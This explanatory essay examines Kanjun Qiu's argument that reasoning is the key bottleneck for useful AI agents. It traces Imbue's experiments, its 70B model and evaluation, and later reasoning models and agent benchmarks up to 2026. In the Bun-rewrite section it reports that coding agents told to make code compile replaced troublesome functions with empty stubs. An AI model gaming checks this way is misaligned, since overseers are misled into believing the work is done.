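# Kanjun Qiu's view that reasoning is the key bottleneck for useful AI agents

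## What Qiu argued in 2023 and what she meant by reasoning

Kanjun Qiu is chief executive of Imbue, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that she founded with Josh Albrecht, its chief technology officer. On September 7, 2023, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini, the company changed its name from Generally Intelligent and announced $200 million in new funding at a valuation of more than $1 billion. The Astera Institute, crypto billionaire Jed McCaleb's nonprofit, led the round, and the chipmaker Nvidia took part. The Forbes reporters Konrad and Cai found that Imbue had about 20 people and no demo ready for the public. Imbue wrote in its announcement, "We believe reasoning is the primary blocker to effective AI agents." Qiu told VentureBeat the same thing that week, and in October she defended the claim at length in an interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Why AI Agents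 Don't Work (yet)*.

In this debate, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on a computer or in the world. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, whereas an agent would search for a flight, choose it and book it. Most of the agents Qiu had in mind run on language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to text. A language model treats the probability of a whole text as a product, p(W) = ∏ p(wⱼ | w₍<ⱼ₎), in which each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. The model learns these probabilities in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before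 it gives an answer. Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses on a problem after training.

### From a game world to language

Qiu's view grew out of Avalon, a 3D survival game that the company released in 2022 for testing reinforcement learning. The project did not involve language. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022), which Qiu co-authored, describes 20 kinds of world that demand different skills. In all of them, the agent's one aim is to find food and stay alive, and its only reward is the change in its energy. Sixteen have at most one obstacle between the agent and the food, such as a cliff, a chasm or a door with a latch, and the other four combine several. Scores are scaled so that 0 means acting at random and 1.0 means the average performance of 32 volunteers who played the same worlds in virtual reality.

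The agents scored far below the volunteers. The run with the highest average scored 0.33 on climbing, 0.10 on opening doors, and between 0.01 and 0.09 on the four combined tasks. Even these scores required a curriculum, in which the worlds get harder only as the agent succeeds. Without one, scores were no better than random. Agents learned to open doors by jumping while they gripped the latch, succeeding, as Albrecht and colleagues put it, "without necessarily understanding doors".

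Qiu said on Latent Space that the agents had learned to climb hand over hand and to open doors with several switches and a lever, "but they couldn't do any higher level things". She concluded that "pure reinforcement learning is not a good vehicle for planning and reasoning". The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The team tested three standard algorithms, and the agents were unreliable even at basic skills, with an average score of 0.27, compared with 0.04 on the combined tasks. If those scores are treated roughly as success rates, the agents would complete two basic skills in a row about 8% of the time and three about 2%. Unreliable climbing and jumping could then explain most of the drop, without a separate failure to plan. Qiu partly conceded this when she added that the agents couldn't do the lower-level things consistently either.

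Albrecht gave a more general reason in a December 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Imbue CTO Josh Albrecht on Creating AI Agents for Reasoning*. He argued that people mostly plan and anticipate, and that nobody earns a PhD by attempting one 10,000 times and then doing more of whatever worked. He also said that hard tasks in Avalon became much easier once agents had plans or higher-level actions, but he gave no figures.

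The alternative came from robotics. Qiu credited an experiment called SayCan, which she associated with her friend Chelsea Finn of Stanford, one of its many authors; it was a project of Google's robotics group and the company Everyday Robots. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, started from the fact that a language model knows a good deal about kitchens but nothing about the kitchen in front of the robot. Asked to help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner where there is none. So they gave the robot a library of short skills, each with a label such as "find a sponge", and had the system compute two numbers for every skill:

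- the probability, from the language model, that the label is a sensible next step for the instruction;
- the probability, from a value function that the team trained by reinforcement learning, that the robot would succeed at the skill from its current position.

The system multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest product, adds it to the list of steps and repeats until the winning step is "done". If someone asks for an apple and none is in view, "pick up the apple" gets a low second number, which makes the robot more likely to look for one first. Google Research reported in *Towards Helpful Robots* that the system chose the right sequence of skills 84% of the time.

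SayCan supports planning in language, but it doesn't support dropping reinforcement learning, which supplied the value functions that made up half of the calculation. Ahn and colleagues found that combining the language model with these functions nearly doubled performance. The word "pure" in Qiu's conclusion therefore matters. Generally Intelligent already described its method as a combination of large language models and reinforcement learning before it changed its name, and Albrecht still called the two complementary in 2023.

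Besides capability, Qiu preferred language because it made an agent's reasoning readable. She thought that agents without readable reasoning might well work one day and be fairly general, but she did not want them. Imbue had an internal agent that wrote software tests and, she said, went off the rails all the time. She wanted to see why it had written a particular test and to be able to step in while it was still working.

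### The argument

Reasoning in Qiu's sense covers much more than logic. Imbue listed dealing with uncertainty, knowing when to change approach, asking questions and gathering information, playing out scenarios and making decisions, and making and discarding hypotheses. On Latent Space, Qiu gave the example of writing an essay. A person writes a draft, sees that one part needs more research, does the research, then finds that the outline no longer works and rearranges it. The writer may also notice along the way that the goal has changed. Her other example was an agent that books a flight. It should not keep interrupting its user with questions, but it should ask when the risk is high, so it needs some idea of how certain it is about the flight it is about to buy. She said all of these are things "that we lump under the bucket of reasoning".

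Qiu attributed language models' weakness at reasoning to their training data. The internet contains less explicit reasoning than one would expect, and a model trained to predict internet text will learn little of the reasoning that the text leaves out. Her essay example suggests why so much is missing, though she did not draw the link herself. The essay that gets published online is the final draft, without the abandoned outline. Her main exception was computer code, because it makes explicit what each variable means and what each function does with it.

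Qiu saw reasoning as a set of strategies that people had invented over time, which meant a company could write them down and teach them. One such strategy is noticing that you are confused and then asking what the original claim was, what evidence there is for it and whether that evidence supports it. She dated that habit to the 1600s and the rise of science. Imbue planned to generate training data that showed such strategies in use and include it in pre-training. It also planned to develop techniques that use far more compute at inference time. Albrecht argued for the extra inference compute on the grounds that people in a chat window will not wait long for a slightly better answer, but do not care how long an agent takes when it works overnight.

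Some evidence for this existed, but little was public. Albrecht told The Cognitive Revolution that the demo behind the funding round used ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to trick language models. Each item gives a passage and a statement, and the model has to decide whether the statement is true, false or impossible to judge. If the passage credits a song to two writers and the statement credits it to only one, a model tends to say "true" because the name is there. Imbue's system broke such questions into smaller ones, such as "Who are all the writers?", and combined the answers. Albrecht said the results were much better, but Imbue did not write the work up. ANLI tests reading and inference, so even a large gain on it does not show how much an agent would improve.

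There was much more direct evidence that agents had a problem. When a host of Latent Space asked Qiu which of Imbue's internal agents were the most and least successful, she answered, "The agents don't work." The exceptions did very small, specific things, such as changing the color of a button on a website. Albrecht had told VentureBeat that most of the company's agents were "really bad".

### Errors over many steps

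An agent can be useless even when its model is usually right. If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, and no mistake can be undone, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table illustrates this formula and does not come from Qiu.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 1% | about 0 |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
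| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

Albrecht used the first row himself when he said that a system that is right 80% of the time is fairly likely to fail if it does ten things in a row. In May 2024, in Practical AI's *Full-stack approach for effective AI agents*, he said that people building products can quickly get a first version that looks amazing and is right 60% or 70% of the time, but that each further gain, from 80% to 90% to 99%, takes a lot of work. Qiu compared this to self-driving cars, where the last fifth of the problem is the hard part.

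Real agents don't meet either of the formula's assumptions. Their errors cluster, because a misread goal spoils every later step, and many errors can be repaired. If an agent goes wrong on 5% of its steps but notices and fixes four out of five of those errors, its rate of uncorrected errors falls to 1%, and its chance of finishing a 20-step task rises from 36% to 82%. This is probably the best argument for Qiu's broad definition of reasoning, which includes noticing trouble and changing course. But a software test or a human reviewer can catch the same mistakes without the model reasoning any better.

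### Her position on scale

One of the hosts asked Qiu about a view he attributed to the programmer George Hotz, that with enough compute a model will eventually figure out for itself why people made the decisions they did. Qiu rejected it, saying, "I think we're much more explicit." She said Imbue did not expect a model to work out what the plan should be just from being given enough data. The company generated data based on its own ideas of what reasoning consists of.

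Her argument still called for large models. Imbue described models of more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a cluster of about 10,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. The founders told Konrad and Cai that this was about as much computing power as OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, the strongest public model of the time. Albrecht told The Cognitive Revolution that Imbue would train very large models but not the largest possible, because he would rather spend $10 million on a training run, instead of $1 billion, and look for the remaining performance elsewhere. Together, these statements imply that scale is necessary but not sufficient. Qiu rejected the idea that more of the same data would produce reasoning on its own.

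### Reasoning and the other blockers

Qiu saw a second bottleneck besides reasoning. When the hosts asked her what ceiling Imbue's agents had hit, she said "reasoning plus abstractions". An abstraction here is a layer of software that people can build on without thinking about what happens underneath, just as programmers today seldom think about a processor's registers. Language models make a poor layer of this kind, which Qiu called "leaky", because their output is partly random and a small change in the prompt can change the result. She estimated that making that output dependable was "maybe 50% plus of the work", and said that this work would remain even with models that reason well.

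That is a large concession, because by her own estimate a model that reasoned well would still leave at least half of the job to do. At the end of the interview, she said the most interesting unsolved question in AI was how to turn these random systems into something people can rely on and build upon. She also named memory as a blocker for the hardest and longest tasks. A scientist picks up countless small facts over a career, many of them only once, and she doubted that looking up stored documents could replace that, though she thought it was good enough for things like a user's preferences. In Imbue's *Developing agents that can reason and code*, an excerpt from another podcast that autumn, one of the two founders even denied that any single technology was missing for agents, and said agents would take over more uses as their abilities, including reasoning, improved.

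So "primary blocker" has to mean the largest of several obstacles. Whether reasoning is the largest depends on what counts as reasoning.

Imbue's definition makes it hard to separate failures of reasoning from other failures. Suppose an agent books the wrong flight because it forgot that its user never flies overnight, misread the airline's page, or got an old price from the search tool. The first looks like a failure of memory, but under Imbue's definition all three can also count as failures of reasoning, because the agent should have doubted what it remembered, looked at the page again, or asked before it paid. If reasoning includes knowing when to ask and when to change the plan, almost any failure qualifies, and the claim that reasoning holds agents back comes close to saying that agents fail because they do not act sensibly.

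A narrow definition of reasoning is no better. Albrecht described an internal experiment with children's logic puzzles, such as those where Billy, Sally and Jenny each own an object of a different color. Very small models learned to solve them very well but were, in his words, "trash at everything else". If reasoning meant only solving such puzzles, it was hardly the bottleneck for useful agents. Albrecht admitted that the field did not yet have the right terms, and his own attempt at a definition, "a set of heuristics or skills or ways of transforming information", is about as broad as Qiu's.

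A test of Qiu's claim would have to measure reasoning separately from success as an agent, using problems that need no tools or long memory. It would then compare two models with the same pre-training, one of which reasons better by that measure, in the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and feedback). If Qiu was right, the better reasoner should complete clearly more tasks, and its lead should at first widen as tasks get longer, because small gains per step compound. Improving the harness while keeping the model fixed should help less.

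SayCan offers a small precedent for both halves of the test. Ahn and colleagues found that a better language model improved the robot's performance with nothing else changed, and that the value functions around the model nearly doubled it. So in the experiment that turned Qiu toward language, the components around the model mattered at least as much as the 2023 slogan would lead a reader to expect the model to matter. Similarly, reasoning would not have been the primary blocker for agents on computers if better memory, tools and checks around an unchanged model improved them more than better reasoning inside an unchanged harness. This would be true even if someone could still describe every remaining failure as poor judgment.

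## How Imbue tried to train a model for reasoning, 2023 to 2024

Imbue set out to act on Qiu's claim by generating training data, using extra compute at inference time, and building agents that its own staff would use every day.

Qiu told Latent Space that Imbue used its own models and others to generate examples of strategies such as noticing confusion. She said generated data was nearly as good as data labelled by people. A host objected that a model trained this way only resamples a distribution that already differs from the human one. Qiu replied that the difference was intentional, because Imbue wanted to make one part of the distribution "really spiky". Explicit reasoning would then be much more common in the training data than it is on the internet.

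Her answer explains why generated data might contain more reasoning, but not why that reasoning would be good. A model that reasons badly will write bad examples, and someone has to filter them out. This is easier with code than with most other material because a computer can test code by running it.

### Why Imbue started with code

Imbue gave several reasons for starting with agents that code. Its staff spent most of their time programming, so they could use the agents for real work, and an agent that worked would speed up the rest of their research. Tests also give an objective score, since a program either passes them or doesn't.

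Code also lets an agent act. An agent is much more likely to find what a user wants in a table if it can write a database query than if it has to assemble the information without code. Albrecht told Practical AI in May 2024 that an agent that can write software may do things its developers never intended, instead of being limited to the actions they have already programmed.

Imbue's most ambitious argument for training on code was that it improves reasoning in general. The company wrote that "training without code seems to result in models that reason poorly". When a Latent Space host asked Qiu for research findings on this, she gave an intuition instead, describing code as "almost like a curriculum for reasoning".

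### The evidence that code improves reasoning

Some support appeared the same month as Imbue's announcement. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code with models trained on text alone. The model trained with code did better on most reasoning tasks, few of which involved programming, and beat a text-only model five times its size.

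The comparison had a serious flaw. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) pointed out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the model with code had trained on about 42 billion tokens (words and word fragments), while the others had trained on about 26.5 billion. Some of its lead may have come from the extra training.

Petty and colleagues ran a more controlled test on models with 374 million parameters. In one version they replaced text with code while keeping the total amount of data fixed, and in the other they added code to a fixed amount of text. More code improved performance on arithmetic and on tasks whose answers have a formal structure, such as turning a sentence into logical notation, but it could hurt performance on grammar and knowledge of the world.

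In the most favorable controlled study, *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2025), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues pre-trained 64 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. With the amount of data fixed, a mix of 25% code did best on reasoning in ordinary language, 3.4% better than no code. A model trained only on code did 18.3% worse. The largest gains, of 8% to 9%, came from training first on a lot of code and then mostly on text. These are relative gains, so a score of 50 would rise to about 54.

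One of their experiments also supports using generated data, as Imbue planned to do, at least when someone can check it. Among models trained only on code, replacing a tenth of the web code with generated, formally verified Python problems raised reasoning scores by 9%.

Other results are mixed. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled data on existing models and put the best share of code at 15% to 25%. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a model trained on code before mathematics solved 21.9% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 20.5% for mathematics alone. Mixing code and mathematics in a single stage lowered the score to 17.6%. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that as the share of code rose, billion-parameter models did worse on physical common sense but better on some tests of social reasoning. It also warned that such findings from small models may not hold for larger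 ones.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They separated standalone programs from documents that mix code with explanation, then removed only the programs from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and replaced them with more of everything else. The model trained with the programs scored 14% lower on mathematics on average than the model trained without them. It scored 23% lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the two models scored almost the same on GSM8K.

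Zhao and colleagues then replaced some of the mathematical text with passages that show intermediate steps, without increasing the total amount of mathematics. Average scores in mathematics rose by 18%, although scores on GSM8K fell by 6%. This supports Qiu's underlying idea that models need to see reasoning written out, but counts against the idea that programs are an especially good source of it. The gains in earlier studies may have come partly from the explanations around the code.

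Imbue's own experiments didn't support its claim about code either. The company's *Open-sourcing CARBS* reports more than 1,400 small training runs with different mixes of data. Python was only about as useful as ordinary web pages, even though Python questions made up about 40% of the score. Code in other languages made no significant difference, and books and Wikipedia were by far the most valuable sources. Code might still help larger models, since these had at most about 3 billion parameters, but Imbue used these runs to choose the data for its large model.

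### The 70-billion-parameter model

Imbue presented that model on June 25, 2024, in *Training a 70B model from scratch*. About a dozen engineers and researchers built it. It had 70 billion parameters, fewer than the 100 billion or more that Imbue had described in 2023. Imbue trained it on 2 trillion tokens, while Meta had trained Llama 3 70B, an open model of the same size, on more than seven times as many.

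The company did only one pre-training run at this size, so it had to choose good settings in advance. Engineers call these settings hyperparameters. They include the number of layers in the network and the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step of training. Imbue chose them with the help of CARBS, short for Cost-Aware Pareto-Region Bayesian Search, an optimizer that Fetterman, Kitanidis and colleagues (2023) had introduced in *Tune As You Scale*, with Qiu as a co-author. According to Imbue's *Scaling Laws For Every Hyperparameter Via Cost-Aware HPO* and its later account of the large model, the method works like this:

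1. Researchers train many small models with different settings, and record how well each one does and how many GPU-hours it takes.
2. CARBS fits two statistical models to the results, one that predicts performance from the settings and one that predicts cost.
3. It identifies the runs that no cheaper run has matched. Together they form the Pareto frontier, the best performance found so far at each cost.
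4. It proposes new settings close to this frontier, the researchers try them, and the cycle repeats.
5. The researchers look at how the best value of each setting changes as runs get more expensive, and extend that trend to a run much larger than any they have tried.

This needs a score that can detect small improvements in weak models. Accuracy didn't work, because untuned small models nearly always answered "A". Imbue therefore fine-tuned each model (trained it a little further) on multiple-choice questions. It then measured the model's loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct letter. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.92, even if the model still assigns a higher probability to a wrong letter and its accuracy stays the same.

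After choosing the data, Imbue used more than 400 further runs to work out how seven settings should change with scale. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter model as an intermediate step. A curve fitted to the smaller runs accurately predicted the score of the 70-billion-parameter model. But one filter for web pages that seemed very helpful in the small runs made no difference in larger ones.

CARBS helped Imbue train a large model on the first attempt, but it did not test whether special data makes a model reason better. Imbue lists its data sources as web pages, code, books, Wikipedia, StackExchange questions and answers, legal texts and scientific papers. It does not mention the generated reasoning that Qiu had described, and in its announcement it lists data generation among its other projects. Albrecht told Latent Space, in *State of the Art* (2024), that some apparent gains from changing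 the data had largely "evaporated" once CARBS tuned the other settings properly.

### How Imbue tested it

*Sanitized open-source datasets for natural language and code understanding* describes the 11 public question sets Imbue chose for its evaluation. They cover reading comprehension, science, ethics, common sense and arithmetic. Imbue left out MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, because it thought a model should look facts up and pre-training should focus on reasoning. It turned every question into multiple choice, and a model had to answer with a single letter.

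Many of the public questions were ambiguous or wrong, so Imbue paid people to judge them. For each question, ten people each gave an answer, a confidence rating and a rating for each of 13 possible faults, which makes 150 judgments per question and 450,000 for 3,000 questions. According to a footnote, however, Imbue analyzed only 1,000 of the questions. It used them to train a version of Llama 3 70B to tell the better half of the questions from the worse half. This filter was right 61% of the time, not much better than chance, and Imbue used it to remove the worst 4.2% of the public questions.

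Imbue also corrected 179 wrong answers in the public test data, which it found by checking questions that most of the models were marked wrong on. This method misses any wrong answer that the models shared, so the corrections probably raised all the models' scores.

On the cleaned questions, Imbue's model came close to Llama 3 70B and beat GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. But Imbue had fine-tuned its own model and the Llama models on other questions from the same 11 sets, while GPT-4o had only a prompt to go on. An earlier experiment of Imbue's gives an idea of how much this matters:

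| Test | Tuned on all the tests | Tuned on all except this one | Tuned on very simple dummy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa (social situations) | 85% | 75% | 68% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 88% | 79% | 65% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 85% | 70% | 56% |

Training on examples from a particular test raised a model's score on that test by 9 to 15 percentage points, even if the model had already been trained on the others. Imbue disclosed this advantage. Its model's largest leads over GPT-4o included those on ETHICS, which requires judging whether an action is acceptable, and ANLI, the set of trick questions used for the company's 2023 demo. The correct answers on both tests depend on how the people who wrote them judged borderline cases, which a model can learn from examples.

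The effect is even clearer in the new code-comprehension test. Imbue generated short Python programs and asked multiple-choice questions about their output, with wrong options based on common mistakes in following the code. GPT-4o and the two other commercial models scored about 70% to 75%, while Imbue's model and both Llama models were nearly perfect after fine-tuning. Imbue concluded that the fine-tuned models had learned the quirks of how it generated the programs.

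Llama 2 70B is a fairer comparison, because Imbue deliberately matched its size and amount of training data and fine-tuned both models in the same way. The two did about equally well on most of the tests, but Imbue's model was worse overall, mainly because of GSM8K and a set of science questions. Roughly matching an ordinary model from the year before was an engineering achievement for a dozen people, but there was no sign that Imbue's model reasoned better.

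The evaluation was also a poor test of reasoning in Qiu's sense, because a model that can only answer with one letter can't ask a question, gather information or change its approach. The one-letter rule also barred chain of thought, which Imbue said was why GPT-4o did badly on GSM8K. That result suggests the other part of Imbue's plan, more computation at inference time, was more promising. Less than three months later, OpenAI released o1, a model built around inference-time computation.

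Imbue made this choice because its smallest models wrote so badly that it could not usefully compare their longer answers, and because it believed that a better pre-trained model would also give better answers after further training. It did not test that belief on agents.

Even as a test of single answers, the evaluation could no longer distinguish well between models. On several of the 11 sets, all six models answered the clear questions almost perfectly. The remaining differences mostly reflected how well a model guessed the answers people had given to bad questions.

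Albrecht had seen something similar in Imbue's evaluation data. He told Practical AI that systems usually failed because of an incomplete request rather than a basic error by the model. He had also found it "really annoying" to review large amounts of code from an internal prototype, and wanted the agent to point out its assumptions and the lines most likely to be wrong. Clearer requests and easier review would help even if the model stayed the same.

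Imbue released the cleaned datasets, the human judgments, CARBS and its scripts for running a large cluster, but Albrecht told Latent Space that the company was not releasing the model's weights. Imbue's accounts of the project don't mention a larger model, and it is unclear whether the company ever finished one of the size it described in 2023.

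## What reasoning models did for agents, 2024 to 2026

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 12%, while o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. OpenAI said scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it did not publish its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025, when it released DeepSeek-R1, a model of similar strength.

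### How a reasoning model learns

Earlier models could also write out their steps if asked, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, noted in early 2025 that models like the original GPT-4 gained little from longer chains of thought. Reinforcement learning changed this. DeepSeek gave its model problems with answers that a computer could check, and rewarded it for a correct final answer whether or not its steps were sound.

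Suppose the problem is to write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. One training step then goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes eight attempts, each a chain of thought followed by a program. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A computer runs each program on a set of tests. Two pass and earn a reward of 1. Six fail, perhaps because they forget that a list of even length has two middle values, and earn 0.
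3. The training software compares each reward r with the rest of the group by computing A = (r − mean) / standard deviation. The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is +1.73 for the attempts that passed and −0.58 for those that failed.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that the words in the passing attempts, including their chains of thought, become a little more likely, and the words in the failing attempts a little less likely. A cap keeps any single step from changing the model too much.

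If a model's attempts pass more often when it first tries its program on a short list, training on thousands of problems makes that habit more common, even though nobody tells the model to do it. Bad habits can become more common in the same way if the tests don't catch them.

If all eight attempts fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but one with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never produce anything to reward. The method therefore depends on pre-training to make the model good enough to succeed sometimes. The reinforcement learning itself can then be cheap. Epoch AI cited an estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on it for R1, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training a model.

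### Compared with the 2023 argument

Imbue was right that a company could train reasoning directly, without waiting for it to emerge from more internet text, and that extra compute at inference time would help. It was less right about the method. Qiu wanted to write down people's reasoning strategies and add examples of them to the pre-training data. DeepSeek trained one version of its model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning on top of a pre-trained model, with no worked examples of reasoning. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and go back to try another approach. Imbue had listed changing approach as a part of reasoning. R1-Zero developed it through rewards for right answers, though its pre-training data probably included many examples of people doing it.

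Qiu's remark that pure reinforcement learning is a poor vehicle for planning and reasoning is compatible with R1-Zero's success, because "pure" means something different when people apply it to R1-Zero. Qiu was talking about the agents in Avalon, which started out acting at random and knew no language. R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned from trillions of words, and people call it "pure" because nobody showed it how to reason. The Avalon agents learned nothing without a curriculum because they were in the same position as the model whose attempts all fail.

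R1 is harder to reconcile with Albrecht's remark that nobody earns a PhD by trial and error. Reasoning models learn by something close to trial and error, though on far shorter problems.

Generated data also mattered, but mostly after reinforcement learning had produced a good model to generate it. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning alone, and it reached 47% on AIME. The same base model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on examples written by R1. This is close to what Imbue had planned, and it solves the problem of filtering out bad examples by discarding those that end in a wrong answer. Epoch AI suggested that such examples could also improve ordinary models, and thought xAI had probably used them for the non-reasoning version of Grok-3.

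### Better reasoning inside an agent

None of this shows that better reasoning makes a better agent. The most direct early test is in Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024), published the day o1 was released. Cognition makes Devin, an agent that writes software. The commercial version of Devin used models trained further on private data, so Cognition built a simplified version for the test, Devin-Base, and replaced GPT-4o with o1 models in several parts.

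Cognition's benchmark resembles real work. Devin gets a Linux machine and has to set up its own tools. It can chat with a simulated user, who may reveal more if asked. Software tests check the result where possible, and otherwise another agent opens the finished product and inspects it. Cognition scores each run between 0 and 1 and averages the scores from several runs.

Cognition reported "significant performance improvements" from switching Devin to o1. In one task, Devin had to judge the sentiment of a social media post with two software libraries, and ran into an error message about a third library that handles emoji. The fix was to install an older version of the emoji library, as a web page about one of the other two explained, though the message made it look as if the emoji code contained a mistake. Devin often went wrong here with GPT-4o, but with o1-preview it consistently looked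 online and found the answer. This is reasoning in Qiu's sense, since Devin had to doubt the obvious explanation and gather information, though it also needed a web browser.

The version of Devin that customers were using still scored highest, at 74.2%, though Cognition had not yet fully adapted it to o1. Extra training on similar tasks and a more complete system could evidently make up for weaker general reasoning. The test is also limited as evidence because Cognition was an early-access partner of OpenAI and used its own benchmark, and OpenAI had not said whether o1 and GPT-4o shared the same pre-training.

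METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a broader measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, from March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on tasks that took from seconds to hours, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to agents. They fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 9 minutes and o1 one of about 39. But the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had already reached about 28 minutes. So reasoning training helped, but other improvements had closed much of the gap without it.

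The time horizon of AI models, the length of task they complete 50% of the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster from 2024. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. For the dependable agents Qiu had in mind, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would matter more, and it is much shorter.

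### Agents in late 2026

Some agents now do jobs that nobody would have given them in 2023. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought a rewrite would take a small team a full year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, but the new version is in real use. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, inspected his copy of Anthropic's coding agent and confirmed that it runs on the Rust version.

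Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules for the rewrite with Claude and tried them on three files before running up to 64 copies of the model at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others, which saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, looked for bugs. The compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, then found about 16,000 errors, which became the next tasks. The last step was to run Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million separate checks. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

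The agents made poor decisions. Some ran commands that disrupted the others' work. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. He monitored them for most of the 11 days and corrected their instructions instead of their code. The job also suited agents unusually well, because the old program defined exactly what the new one had to do. A better model clearly mattered, since Sumner tried the rewrite to test one and had not expected it to work. But nobody ran the same process with an older model, so there is no way to tell how much of the success was due to the new one.

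Agents do less well at work that is harder to check. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" automate their own institute, Epoch AI. Epoch had given six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. These models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones that led Epoch's general index of capabilities, and none met the standard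 for employees.

One of the October failures bears on Qiu's claim. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A careful researcher would have noticed the problem and checked the setup, the habit Qiu had described on Latent Space. Yet the same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Solving well-defined problems no longer looks like the main bottleneck, but reasoning in Qiu's sense, which includes noticing and checking for such errors, may still be.

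### Other candidates for the bottleneck

An early 2025 article from Epoch AI explained this pattern differently. Reinforcement learning works best when the model already has the relevant knowledge from pre-training and a computer can easily check its answers. Mathematics meets both conditions, but video editing meets neither because little of an editor's skill is written down and judging each cut takes time. On this account, the bottleneck is feedback. The article gave a 60% chance that AI would prove theorems better than the best mathematicians by the end of 2027, and predicted that dependable computer-use agents would arrive much later.

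The predicted order has held so far, although computer use has improved quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. That is useful, but not dependable enough for making purchases unsupervised. Skill in mathematics also doesn't carry over perfectly to software. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 points to 167.

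In 2025, researchers disputed whether reasoning models reason well even on simple puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave the models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The models solved small versions but failed completely once there were enough disks, even when the researchers supplied the method. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models had to type out every move, and that some of the study's other puzzles had no solution. When he asked for a program to print the moves, the models did well.

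The arithmetic favors Lawsen's reading. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023, and a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish only 36% of its attempts. Apple's result still holds for models working without tools, but an agent can write and run the program, which removes the failure without improving the model.

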